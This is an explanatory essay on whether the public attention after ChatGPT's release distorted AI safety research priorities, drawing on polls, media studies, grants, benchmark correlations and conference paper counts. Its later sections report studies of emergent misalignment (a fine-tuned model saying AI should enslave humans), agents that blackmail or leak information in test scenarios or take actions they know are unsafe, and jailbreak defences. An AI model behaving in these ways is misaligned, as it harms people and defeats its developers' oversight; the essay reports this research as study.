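# Whether the public attention that followed ChatGPT distorted AI safety priorities

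## The surge of attention in 2023 and what would count as distortion

On 30 November 2022, the San Francisco company OpenAI publicly released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers typed questions and requests in conversational text. Over the following year, the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), until then mostly a specialist subject, reached front pages, legislatures and heads of government. Researchers who had studied those dangers for years suddenly had the public's attention. It is still disputed whether that attention changed their work, and if so, whether for the worse.

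### The fields before ChatGPT

AI safety, broadly, is work to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. Many researchers use the term more narrowly, for harm from highly capable systems that pursue the wrong aims, serve malicious users or escape human control. The technical core of the narrow field is alignment, which means building systems that try to do what their designers intend. Alignment is hard because developers train modern systems by rewarding outputs that score well, rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and behaviour that nobody wanted can also score well. The field worries most about catastrophic risks, which involve mass casualties or comparable damage, for instance through a biological weapon or a large cyberattack. The extreme case is existential risk, meaning human extinction or permanent loss of control over humanity's future.

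AI ethics is work on the harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions that nobody is accountable for.

Before ChatGPT, AI ethics researchers were already studying language models, and AI safety researchers already had a literature on extinction. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the open letter that became the best-known document of the surge, cites earlier work from both fields. Its ethics references include *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues warned that ever larger language models absorb prejudice from their training text and use a great deal of energy. Its safety references include Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), about keeping control of machines more capable than people, and Joseph Carlsmith's 2022 report on whether power-seeking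 AI is an existential risk.

### From a "research preview" to Bletchley Park

OpenAI (2022) presented ChatGPT as a free research preview to gather users' feedback, and as a sibling of InstructGPT, an earlier model trained to follow instructions. According to an account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2023), some employees bet on how many people would try the tool in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. A million people tried it within five days. Many employees, including some who worked on safety, had not noticed the launch.

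The number of early ChatGPT users is less certain than people usually suggest. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) cited estimates of 100 million users in January. Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* reported more than 30 million after two months, citing two people with knowledge of the company's figures. Even the lower number made ChatGPT one of the fastest-growing software products in memory.

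Press coverage of ChatGPT picked up later than its use did. Columbia Journalism Review's *How the media is covering ChatGPT* reviewed six months of reporting on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Journalists noticed the launch, but the review dated the main rise in online coverage to January and February 2023, around the time that the media company BuzzFeed announced it would use ChatGPT for content and Microsoft added a related chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The Bing chatbot soon made news itself when it told a technology journalist to leave his wife (Murray, 2023).

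On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model. The pause letter, dated 22 March, followed within days, though the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio co-signed it on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer AI systems* (2023). Its signatories asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. They wanted the pause spent on shared safety protocols, with outside experts auditing compliance. They also asked for new regulators, tracking of large computing resources, watermarks on synthetic content, liability for harm and public money for technical safety research. They warned of dangers ranging from propaganda and lost jobs to loss of control of civilisation. Some ethics researchers immediately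 rejected the letter's framing. It eventually gathered 31,810 signatures.

Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most capable systems. No leader of Meta signed. On 1 and 2 November, the British government hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park for governments and AI companies, where 28 countries and the European Union endorsed a joint declaration.

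Some safety researchers sought this attention. The organisers of a short statement on extinction risk explained in its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that the statement might open up discussion. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, their announcement to an online forum, they said more bluntly that they hoped to make concern about existential risk more acceptable for respectable people to express in public. Any harm from the attention is therefore partly the result of a strategy that people in the field chose.

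### How large the surge was

The most useful polling comes from the Pew Research Center, which has asked American adults for several years whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. Pew's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023), a survey of 11,201 people, found that 52% were more concerned, up from 38% in December 2022. According to Pew's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023), the December survey ran from the 12th to the 18th, about two weeks after ChatGPT came out, so it is not a true baseline from before the release. But the figure was 37% in November 2021, when the wording was slightly different, so it seems unlikely that those two weeks had changed many people's minds. Pew's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) continues the series.

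| Pew survey | More concerned (%) | Equally both (%) | More excited (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

Nearly all of the rise in concern came in less than eight months. Over the same period, the share of adults who had heard "a lot" about AI grew by less, from 26% to 33%. Concern rose by 16 points among those who had heard a lot and by 19 points among those who had heard a little.

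Pew's question is seriously limited here because people who fear for their privacy and people who fear extinction give the same answer. The Center for AI Safety cited a more relevant poll, in which 61% of Americans thought that AI threatens humanity's future, but it gave no earlier figure for comparison.

The tone on Twitter also became more negative, but for a different reason. In *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025) analysed 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT from its first two months. Programmers and other technical people arrived early and mostly liked it, while people who write for a living arrived later and were more sceptical. Average sentiment fell mainly because the sceptics joined, and much less because early enthusiasts changed their minds. Newcomers can't explain Pew's result, because Pew samples the whole adult population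 each time, so some Americans did change their answer.

*An Alien in the Newsroom* (Sanguinetti and Palomo, 2024) compared AI headlines in ten European and American newspapers for six months on either side of ChatGPT's release. The total rose from 273 to 1,409, and the monthly count from 44 in November to 446 in May. Negative headlines became more common, although positive ones still outnumbered them. The study also measured "AI anxiety" with an index based on features such as headlines that make AI the actor, verbs that describe machines as if they were human, and references to an uncertain future. The index rose by 61% in regional newspapers and fell by 7% in national ones. It deserves less weight than the headline counts because its components are not very consistent with one another (a reliability coefficient of 0.587, where researchers usually want about 0.7) and some regional papers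 had published very few AI headlines before the release.

A common worry was that this attention was a moral panic, a burst of hostile public concern out of proportion to the threat. Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) tested for one in the Netherlands in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*. They collected 2,056 Dutch news articles from January to October 2023 and used software to score whether each sentence mentioning ChatGPT was favourable and whether its vocabulary was strong or weak. Meanwhile, they repeatedly surveyed a panel of Dutch adults. If a panic was building, both the press and the public should have increasingly treated ChatGPT as powerful and harmful.

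The researchers found no upward trend in how powerful ChatGPT appeared in press coverage. The overall tone showed no trend either, though the share of negative sentences fell. Awareness of ChatGPT in the panel rose from 56% to 88%. People who read more coverage learned of ChatGPT sooner, but the slant of their usual newspapers did not predict what they thought of it. Views of its effect on society became slightly more positive over time.

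The averages in the study's appendix show one shift between the January–February and March–April waves. The expected size of ChatGPT's effect rose from 4.83 to 5.17 on a seven-point scale, and the expected benefit to society fell from 3.58 to 3.32. By the autumn the benefit score was back at 3.59. The dip coincided with the release of GPT-4 and the pause letter, but the group answering also grew as more people heard of ChatGPT, so newcomers may explain some of the dip.

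The Dutch study is good evidence against a panic that kept escalating through 2023. It is weak evidence about the initial jump, because it has no data from before ChatGPT's release. It also would have missed any article about AI and extinction that didn't mention ChatGPT. This is probably why its findings look so different from those of Sanguinetti and Palomo, who had data from before the release and counted headlines about AI in general. The two studies are compatible with a single sharp rise in late 2022 and early 2023, followed by coverage that was heavy but not increasingly alarmed.

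Two small studies offer limited evidence against the idea that attention pushed in a single direction, though neither settles which dangers the public was hearing about. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examined 74 Swedish opinion pieces on AI published up to October 2023, 31 of them by academics and 14 by politicians. It found more emphasis from 2022 onward on short-term risks, meaning concrete problems here and now. By contrast, the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* found that comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons or climate change were common in all three newspapers studied.

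### Attention, capability and commerce

More capable models and strong commercial pressure to sell them arrived at the same time as the public attention. Either the models or the pressure could have changed what safety researchers did, even without the attention.

Capability is the easier one to separate, at least at first. OpenAI had finished training the model behind ChatGPT in early 2022, according to the launch text copied in Automation Inside's *Introducing ChatGPT*. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* reported at the time that OpenAI had also released a closely related model, davinci-003, in the same week as the chatbot, but that model never became widely known. ChatGPT mostly added a free web page and a conversational manner, and rivals complained that the underlying technology was not new. So from December 2022 until GPT-4 appeared in March,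 public attention grew enormously while the most advanced models improved rather little.

Commercial activity increased in the same months. By early February OpenAI had its $10 billion deal with Microsoft, which was building OpenAI's technology into Office and Bing. Rauchfleisch and colleagues count that partnership among the reasons ChatGPT caught on so widely. That leaves perhaps six or eight weeks when attention was high, models were roughly unchanged and companies had barely begun competing to sell them. Research projects take longer than that, so dates alone cannot identify the cause of a change in research.

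Comparing groups can help separate the effects of attention, capability and commerce. A university researcher and a company's safety team read the same headlines, but only the company has a product to protect. Commerce is the likelier cause if only the company's team turned to chatbot misbehaviour (offensive, false, manipulative or otherwise unwanted output from a deployed assistant), and attention or capability is likelier if both did. People who already had access to strong models in 2022 could respond to capability before the public knew about it, so ChatGPT's fame cannot have caused any change of topic among them before November. An effect of attention alone should weaken as coverage falls, although an institute founded or a law passed during the surge may outlast it. Researchers' own accounts of why they changed subject are the most direct evidence, but faulty memory and self-justification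 make them less reliable.

These tests will not separate the causes completely. A company fears a screenshot of its chatbot insulting someone because customers will see it, so publicity creates commercial pressure. The Bing episode was both news and evidence that a large company had released a system it could not reliably control. A researcher who changed topics because of that evidence was responding to information about risk, even if she first read about it in a newspaper.

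### Two standards for distortion

Distortion here means a shift of effort, caused by public attention rather than new evidence about risk, away from problems that would have, or should have, received that effort. "Would have" is a counterfactual standard, based on what researchers would have worked on without the public attention, while "should have" is a normative one, based on what they ought to have worked on given the risks.

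For any topic, let *a* be the share of safety effort it received, *c* the share it would have received without the attention, and *r* the share that the risks justify. Then *a* − *c* is the effect of the attention, and *a* − *r* is the error in the final allocation. The attention made the allocation to that topic worse only if *a* is further from *r* than *c* is.

Suppose, for illustration, that jailbreaks (inputs that make a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse) took 30% of safety effort after ChatGPT and would have taken 10% without the attention that followed. If the risks justified 40%, because the same weakness could one day help someone build a biological weapon, attention partly corrected a neglect. If they justified 5%, it made an existing mistake much worse. The measured shift is 20 points in both cases, so it can't establish whether attention distorted priorities.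 If the share had stayed at 10%, attention would have changed nothing, but the field might still have been badly wrong about jailbreaks.

Nobody can observe *c*, so anyone estimating it must extend earlier trends or find a comparison group. The value of *r* is a judgment about risk. Ethics and safety researchers disagree about it, sometimes sharply, so the same change can look like a distortion to one group and an overdue correction to the other.

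Shares can also be misleading when a field is growing. If 60 of 100 researchers work on catastrophic risk, and a few years later 80 of 200 do, the share has dropped from 60% to 40% while the number has risen by a third. Whether that is a loss depends on whether the extra 20 people would have started this work without the publicity.

### Three claims

One claim is that attention moved effort toward chatbot misbehaviour and away from catastrophic risk. Supporting this claim requires evidence that papers, staff or money shifted in that direction, and a reason to attribute the shift to publicity more than to GPT-4 or commercial pressure.

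Another claim is that publicity intensified the quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety, turning a difference of emphasis into a contest over which field's concerns deserved attention. The pause letter's reference list, which has Bender and Gebru a few lines away from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, shows that the two literatures could be cited together. Supporting the claim would require evidence that relations were better before the surge of attention, or at least that they worsened because of it.

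The remaining claim is that attention helped, mainly by making possible laws and institutions that experts alone could not have obtained. This is compatible with the other two claims, because the attention could have wasted much research effort and embittered two groups of researchers but still have done more good than harm through what governments did.

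## How public attention can change what researchers work on

Public attention can change research only by changing someone's decision about what to study, publish or fund. After ChatGPT's release, this could plausibly have happened for four reasons: the chatbot was free to test, newcomers and reviewers may favour failures they can see, funders respond to public concern, and researchers read the news too.

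### A free chatbot to test

In early 2022, someone who wanted to find faults in a strong language model usually needed a developer account and some programming. After ChatGPT's release on 30 November, they needed only a browser. If this easier access changed what researchers worked on, it would have led to many studies of ChatGPT, weighted toward faults that appear in a single reply, such as offensive text, false statements and successful jailbreaks. The web page showed only the model's answers, so it was no use for interpretability (research into how a model works internally). Short conversations also reveal little about how a system would behave over weeks of unsupervised work.

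ChatGPT brought researchers access to a strong model and public attention at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. Comparing its use with that of davinci-003, a little-known related model released the same week, offers a rough way to do so. Researchers who only wanted a convenient strong model should have used both, and those running thousands of automated tests should have preferred davinci-003. If papers from early 2023 used ChatGPT much more, that would suggest its fame mattered, although the fact that it was free would explain part of the difference.

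Cost still affects what researchers measure. For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with a scoring rule. They left out benchmarks that needed human graders or more than one exchange with the model, and used at most 1,000 questions from each of the rest. These are reasonable ways to limit cost, but if most researchers do the same, the field will know much more about models' first replies than about anything else they do.

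### Failures that a reviewer can see

A jailbreak is easier to demonstrate to a reviewer than the risk that some training method could give a future system hidden aims. One screenshot can show that something went wrong, while the argument about hidden aims takes pages and the reviewer may have no way to check it. Newcomers have additional reasons to study jailbreaks. A student needs a publishable result within months, and a failure in a famous product needs little introduction.

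If public attention changed research topics in this way, most of the change should be among people new to safety, while those who had published on it before 2022 mostly continued their earlier work. Evidence that reviewers favored vivid failures would have to come from their scores, because counts of papers by topic can't show whether papers that display such failures were rated higher than equally sound papers that don't.

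Benchmarks can make such a preference last. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safetywashing* that a popular benchmark draws research effort and money because it gives developers a number to beat. Once a chatbot failure has a benchmark, the next paper on it is much easier to write. Many of the *Safetywashing* researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement, so their criticism did not come from hostility to the field.

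They also describe "safety by association", in which people treat work from well-known safety researchers as safety work even when it would look like ordinary capability research with different framing and authors. This complicates any count of safety papers, because an increase might mean that researchers changed what they studied or only what they called it.

### Grants

Public concern can lead funders to issue new calls for proposals. Evidence of this would be programmes that started after the surge in attention, asked for work on topics in the headlines, and paid researchers who would otherwise have studied something else.

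The main American government programme of 2023 was probably only partly a response to ChatGPT. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) came out on 27 February, less than three months after ChatGPT and before GPT-4 and the pause letter. The National Science Foundation, which pays for much American university research, ran the programme with two private funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. A government agency rarely settles a joint programme that quickly, so the planning probably began before ChatGPT's release. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to the programme as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI.

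NSF's stated topics were general, covering systems that withstand extreme events and monitoring that catches anomalous or unsafe behaviour. NSF later announced $10.9 million in awards. ExecutiveGov counted 11 projects, an average of about $1 million each. Those it described include safety-aware learning algorithms and methods for reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward. NSF spent over $800 million on AI in fiscal year 2023, according to GovCIO Media, so the awards equalled less than 1.4% of that year's AI spending.

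*GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023), which announced awards to a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, began with the spread of AI products since ChatGPT's release. The project itself is about connecting a system's design before use with its adaptation during use, and the project's title would have looked normal in 2021. Public attention seems to have changed how the announcement was introduced, and perhaps nothing else.

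Industry funding followed in October, when the Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million. The fund was mainly for evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its failures before others do). In December OpenAI announced its Superalignment Fast Grants, a $10 million programme run with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. It offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million to academic laboratories, non-profits and individual researchers for work on aligning systems more capable than people. Suggested topics included interpretability and "weak-to-strong generalisation", the question of whether a weaker supervisor can get good behaviour from a stronger model.

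None of these programmes mainly funded work on making chatbots more polite. The red-teaming funding came closest to favouring products already on sale, while the Superalignment funding was explicitly for systems that did not yet exist. Even if public concern helped to release the money, people who already cared about severe risks seem to have had a large say in how to spend it. This is evidence against the view that public attention distorted priorities through funding, at least among the larger grants.

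It is weaker evidence about what grant winners did afterward. Ren and colleagues suspect that some researchers describe capability work as safety work to please funders, but they do not measure how often this happens.

### Researchers read the news too

In 2023, friends and relatives started asking researchers about AI. A researcher who had thought of catastrophe as a distant possibility might begin to picture particular people who were frightened. A chatbot that could manipulate a friend this year may then feel more urgent than a system that could escape control in ten years. Ambition can also change what researchers work on, because solving a problem that an admired public figure calls important can bring recognition. Following the news also takes time away from technical work.

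The effect of news coverage on researchers' priorities is hard to predict. Many of the headlines in spring 2023 were about extinction, which might have made a safety researcher more committed to working on catastrophic risk and an ethics researcher more determined to resist that focus. Following the news can also be useful. A technical solution is less valuable if no company or government would adopt it, and researchers who ignore public debate may not find out that none would.

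The best sign that public attention directly affects what researchers work on would be researchers changing topics while their employer, funding and access to models stayed the same. Researchers who deliberately cut down on AI news would make a good comparison group.

### Present failures as practice for worse ones

Even if public attention redirected research through all four routes, the effort was not necessarily wasted. Some researchers think working on the failures of today's chatbots is the best available practice for dealing with dangerous systems.

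Paul Christiano made this case briefly in a December 2022 post that was mostly about the risk of a public backlash against alignment. He was well placed to make it because in the mid-2010s he had begun developing reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method that made ChatGPT agreeable. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model toward the kind they prefer. In the passage that Stephen Casper quotes, Christiano says that researchers can apply alignment techniques to existing systems, which helps motivate and ground experiments, and that the results may help prevent failures as serious as an AI takeover.

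Casper, another safety researcher, thought the point deserved much more emphasis and gave three reasons for safety researchers to work on near-term problems. One was that harms short of extinction matter in themselves, for the same reason that health and poverty do. Another was that the work would win allies among people who study present harms and felt dismissed by the safety community. A commenter disagreed with the argument about allies, saying that the engineers who build AI find many of those people annoying and that safety researchers would have more influence if they kept their distance.

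Casper's remaining reason is that near-term uses of AI are a testbed for later ones. He could not imagine near-term uses going very well without producing tools and policies that would be useful later. Safe self-driving cars would require better robustness and better detection of unfamiliar situations. Building good recommender systems, which choose what people see online, would require distinguishing what people truly want from what they seem to want. Limiting the harm from AI weapons would produce national and international law. Dealing with discriminatory systems and misused image generators would require legal definitions of harm and ways for victims to seek redress. The resulting bureaucracy might one day slow the release of something dangerous.

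This list is a good defence of near-term work in general, but a weaker defence of the work that public attention might have produced. Working on cars, recommender systems and weapons gives researchers practice with different problems. If publicity drew people away from all of them and toward one chatbot, Casper's argument implies that the field lost some of that practice.

The argument also assumes that today's failure shares a cause with the later one, since otherwise a remedy for it won't carry over. And it assumes that today's failure won't disappear by itself as models improve. If it would, researchers didn't need to practise on it.

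### Nielsen's objection

Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, accepts that alignment methods work on chatbots and thinks this is part of the problem. He first wrote about the subject at length during the surge in public attention, in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), and developed this objection further in *ASI existential risk* (2025). Superintelligence here means systems that outperform people at virtually any cognitive task.

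Nielsen begins with RLHF, which made ChatGPT polite enough for users, journalists and governments to welcome it, whereas earlier chatbots were often offensive. ChatGPT's success then helped start a race for superintelligence, backed by enormous sums of money. Nielsen expects the pattern to repeat, with each improvement in alignment making a more powerful system acceptable to the public and more attractive to buy.

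Nielsen thinks alignment would not make a faster arrival of these systems acceptable, even if it kept them under control, because the main danger is the power they give to whoever uses them. A system capable enough in biology to cure diseases is also capable enough to cause them. One company can train its model to refuse a doomsday cult, but armies, other companies and open-source developers will make different choices, and removing the safeguards from an openly available model can be cheap. Alignment would reduce the risk of a system going out of control while bringing forward a world in which many people can do catastrophic damage.

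He calls technical alignment "market-supplied safety" because companies pay for it as part of making products people want. The market does not pay for much other safety work, such as stopping dangerous technologies from spreading, improving government, or building defences outside the AI companies. He suggests that researchers ask whether their work makes AI companies more central and powerful or builds capacity elsewhere in society. When critics accused him of wanting uncontrolled AI, he replied that they were confusing a subsidiary goal with the main one.

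How much this counts against a researcher depends on what would have happened without her. Companies had strong reasons to make their chatbots polite even without help from people worried about extinction, so her contribution to the speed-up may be small. But she can also claim less credit for safety, because if the company would soon have found the technique anyway, her practice on its chatbot added little protection.

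Nielsen's objection applies to alignment research meant for superintelligence as well as to research on rude chatbots, so it doesn't support the idea that safety work was on the right course until ChatGPT diverted it. He and Casper agree on more than their conclusions suggest, because the laws and institutions on Casper's list are the kind of safety that Nielsen thinks the market neglects.

### Which problems go away by themselves

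*Safetywashing* is directly relevant to whether chatbot failures persist as models improve. Ren and colleagues use the term for presenting progress in general capability as progress in safety, and they asked which safety benchmarks make this easy.

They took 26 chat models and their scores on 12 general benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. After standardising the scores, they calculated the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. Each model's capability score is the weighted sum of its standardised scores. This score captured about 71% of the variation between the models. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by capability and their ranking on each safety benchmark, scoring every benchmark so that higher meant safer. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings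 are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday morality | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | HarmBench | −0.31 |
| Avoiding bias when the facts are unclear | BBQ Ambiguous | −0.37 |
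| Not repeating the user's own opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capability. The general benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so a safety benchmark whose correlation with capability is 0.8 is hardly distinguishable from another test of general ability.

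Critics of the ChatGPT era might be surprised by which safety research this finding counts against. Typical chatbot problems such as jailbreaks and bias did not improve with capability, and flattery of the user got worse. The areas that tracked capability included alignment as ordinary benchmarks measured it, and scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems whose work people cannot fully check. Scalable oversight was popular among researchers who worried about catastrophic risk but had attracted little interest from others. Ren and colleagues advise working on flaws that will remain in future models, which favours jailbreak research over some work with a more serious reputation.

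The study is a limited guide to priorities. A low correlation with capability shows that a benchmark measures something else, but what it measures may be useless. The WMDP result is close to true by definition, because a model that knows more biology also knows more dangerous biology. And a comparison between models cannot show whether a particular safety technique works. For example, GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, is a general knowledge test when used to rank models, but researchers can still use it to test whether a supervision method helps people catch errors.

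Ren and colleagues also name public pressure as a cause of safetywashing. They argue that companies report capability gains as safety gains to look responsible, and do so more when the public or regulators are watching. If so, attention clearly distorts how people describe research, and possibly how they do it. However, the correlations do not test this claim because they do not compare periods of high and low attention.

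Later work has found that the problem goes beyond capability. Desai and colleagues grouped benchmarks by what their creators claimed to measure, and found that safety benchmarks in the same group often ranked models quite differently. This may mean that some benchmarks are bad, or that a word such as "bias" covers several different things. The researchers also found that accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, correlated more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model. If a chatbot's score on one bias test is a poor guide to its score on another, researchers should be cautious about using it to predict how a far more powerful system will behave.

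### Whether remedies carry over

The clearest support for the testbed argument comes from the use of jailbreak defences against requests about weapons. In early 2025 Anthropic described filters trained to catch questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, even when the user disguises them. In an automated test, the filters cut the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic put similar filters on its Claude Opus 4 model that May because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone make such a weapon. The filters address the same failure that produced funny screenshots in 2022, and they draw on much of the same expertise. But they protect against human misuse, and their success provides little evidence about systems that pursue harmful aims of their own.

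Some evidence also suggests that safe behavior in conversation transfers to action. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. One test, AgentHarm, gives a model tools and measures how much of a harmful multi-step task it completes. Another measures whether a model in conversation gives in to jailbreaks. After adjustment for general knowledge, models that did well on one test tended to do well on the other. The correlation was 0.72 across 19 models, but with a wide interval, from 0.17 to 0.97. It could also exist without any transfer if developers that work hard on safety train separately for both situations.

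Wang and colleagues' results show how small samples can mislead. With seven models, they found an apparent trade-off between AgentHarm scores and the ability to recognise harmless records of agents' actions as harmless (a correlation of −0.64), but it disappeared with 18 models (0.02). Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18, at 0.89, but correctly identified only 4% of the harmless records. Depending on the benchmark, it could be called the safest model or one of the least discerning.

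Research on "emergent misalignment" is more relevant to systems with harmful aims. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on thousands of examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not disclose them. The model then began to give misaligned answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, including claims that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model almost never did. The effect disappeared when the training examples made clear that the user wanted flawed code for a security class. So the model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant it was supposed to be, not just to write bad code.

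This supports the assumption that small and large failures can share a cause. It also gives researchers a reason to take minor misbehaviour seriously, because it may be a sign of a broader problem. But it doesn't show that correcting the minor misbehaviour removes the broader problem, and the models in these experiments could not act on their worst answers.

The evidence from AI agents, which take actions as well as answering questions, is less encouraging. Wang and colleagues put models in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information. Models that scored higher on general knowledge tended to behave worse (a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models), though each model took the test only once. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 benchmarks, reports that agents in several of them recognised an action as unsafe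 but took it anyway. Adding safety instructions to the agents' prompts, an easy remedy familiar from chatbots, typically reduced unsafe behaviour by only 5–10%.

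## What conference papers show about research before and after ChatGPT

AI researchers publish much of their work at annual conferences, where other researchers review each paper before the organisers accept it. The largest conferences publish thousands of papers a year, and their proceedings go back long before ChatGPT. Sorting those papers by topic is the most direct way to see whether research changed after its release in November 2022.

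In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) sorted 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. They wanted to know whether AI safety research had addressed racism against Black people as the field grew. They found that it almost never had, since 8 of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race and none named a Black community. To find this out, they counted safety papers by year and topic. Although they were not studying ChatGPT, those counts cover the three years before its release and the three years after.

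Four machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI) supplied 76.5% of the papers, three natural language processing conferences supplied 21.1%, and three conferences on ethics and society supplied the rest. A language model read each title and abstract and classified the paper as ethics, safety, reliability or general machine learning. Safety meant aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control or catastrophe, which is close to the narrow sense of the term. The researchers told the model to keep doubtful papers because a second round could remove papers but not recover them. This left 3,172 candidate safety papers. In the second round, a newer version of the model reread them with much longer instructions, dropped those in which safety was only a minor part, and assigned one main topic to each of the remaining 2,182.

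Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of all accepted papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Most of the increase came after 2023. The conferences published 126 safety papers in 2021 and 2022 combined, 160 in 2023 and 580 in 2024. Safety papers overtook ethics papers in 2025. Ethics papers had also increased since 2020, from 318 to 1,213, but the conferences had nearly tripled in size, so ethics stayed at roughly 5–7% of the total.

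Silva and Oduro checked the sorting by having a model from a different company repeat it on samples. The two models agreed on whether to keep a paper 98% of the time. Because some agreement happens by chance, the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.89 for keeping a paper but only 0.46 for deciding whether safety was more than a side note, which makes that the weakest step. One of the researchers then read every paper on which the models disagreed. This reader sided with the original model in 29 of 34 disagreements on the side-note question. The reader sided with the second model in 18 of 30 disagreements on the initial screening, each time because the original had kept a paper that did not belong. The totals are therefore uncertain, but the growth is much too large for such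 errors to explain, and the count before the second round rose in the same way.

### Shares and counts

The topics of safety research changed too. Interpretability and related work on understanding models fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. Work on attacking, defending and constraining models rose from 18% to 60%. This includes red-teaming, filters and other safeguards, and alignment training such as RLHF. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would reason and choose, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%.

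The change in the number of papers looks quite different from the change in shares. The shares alone seem to match what critics of the ChatGPT era describe, with researchers abandoning deep questions for superficial tests of chatbots. The approximate counts below are each share multiplied by the year's total.

| Topics | Papers in 2020 | Papers in 2025 | Per 10,000 accepted papers, 2020 | Per 10,000 accepted papers, 2025 |
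|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 19 | 417 | 27 | 207 |
| Attacking, defending and constraining models | 6 | 769 | 9 | 381 |
| Agent foundations | 6 | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| All other safety topics | 3 | 88 | 4 | 44 |
| All safety | 34 | 1,282 | 49 | 636 |

Interpretability's share of safety papers fell by 23 percentage points, but only because other safety work grew faster. The number of interpretability papers grew about 22-fold, and their share of all papers at the conferences grew more than sevenfold. These figures give no evidence that researchers abandoned interpretability.

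Agent foundations came closest to losing out. Its output was steady at about six papers a year, or 37 over the six years. If it had grown as fast as the conferences, it would have produced about 17 papers in 2025, perhaps nine more than it did. If it had kept its 2020 share of safety research, it would have produced about 226, but there is no reason to think that a small branch of mathematical theory would have grown nearly 40-fold in five years under any circumstances.

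The 2020 shares are also unreliable because there were only 34 papers that year, so each paper accounts for about three percentage points. If the 34 papers are treated as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval is about 8% to 34% for agent foundations and about 39% to 71% for interpretability. Silva and Oduro mark the shares for any year with fewer than 50 safety papers as unstable. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the fall in interpretability's share to 32.5%, but the size of the fall is very uncertain.

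Paper counts also cannot show whether individual researchers changed topic. Six agent-foundations papers in 2020 and eight in 2025 could come from the same few people, or the later papers could come from newcomers who replaced researchers now working on language models. Distinguishing these cases would require tracking named researchers across the period.

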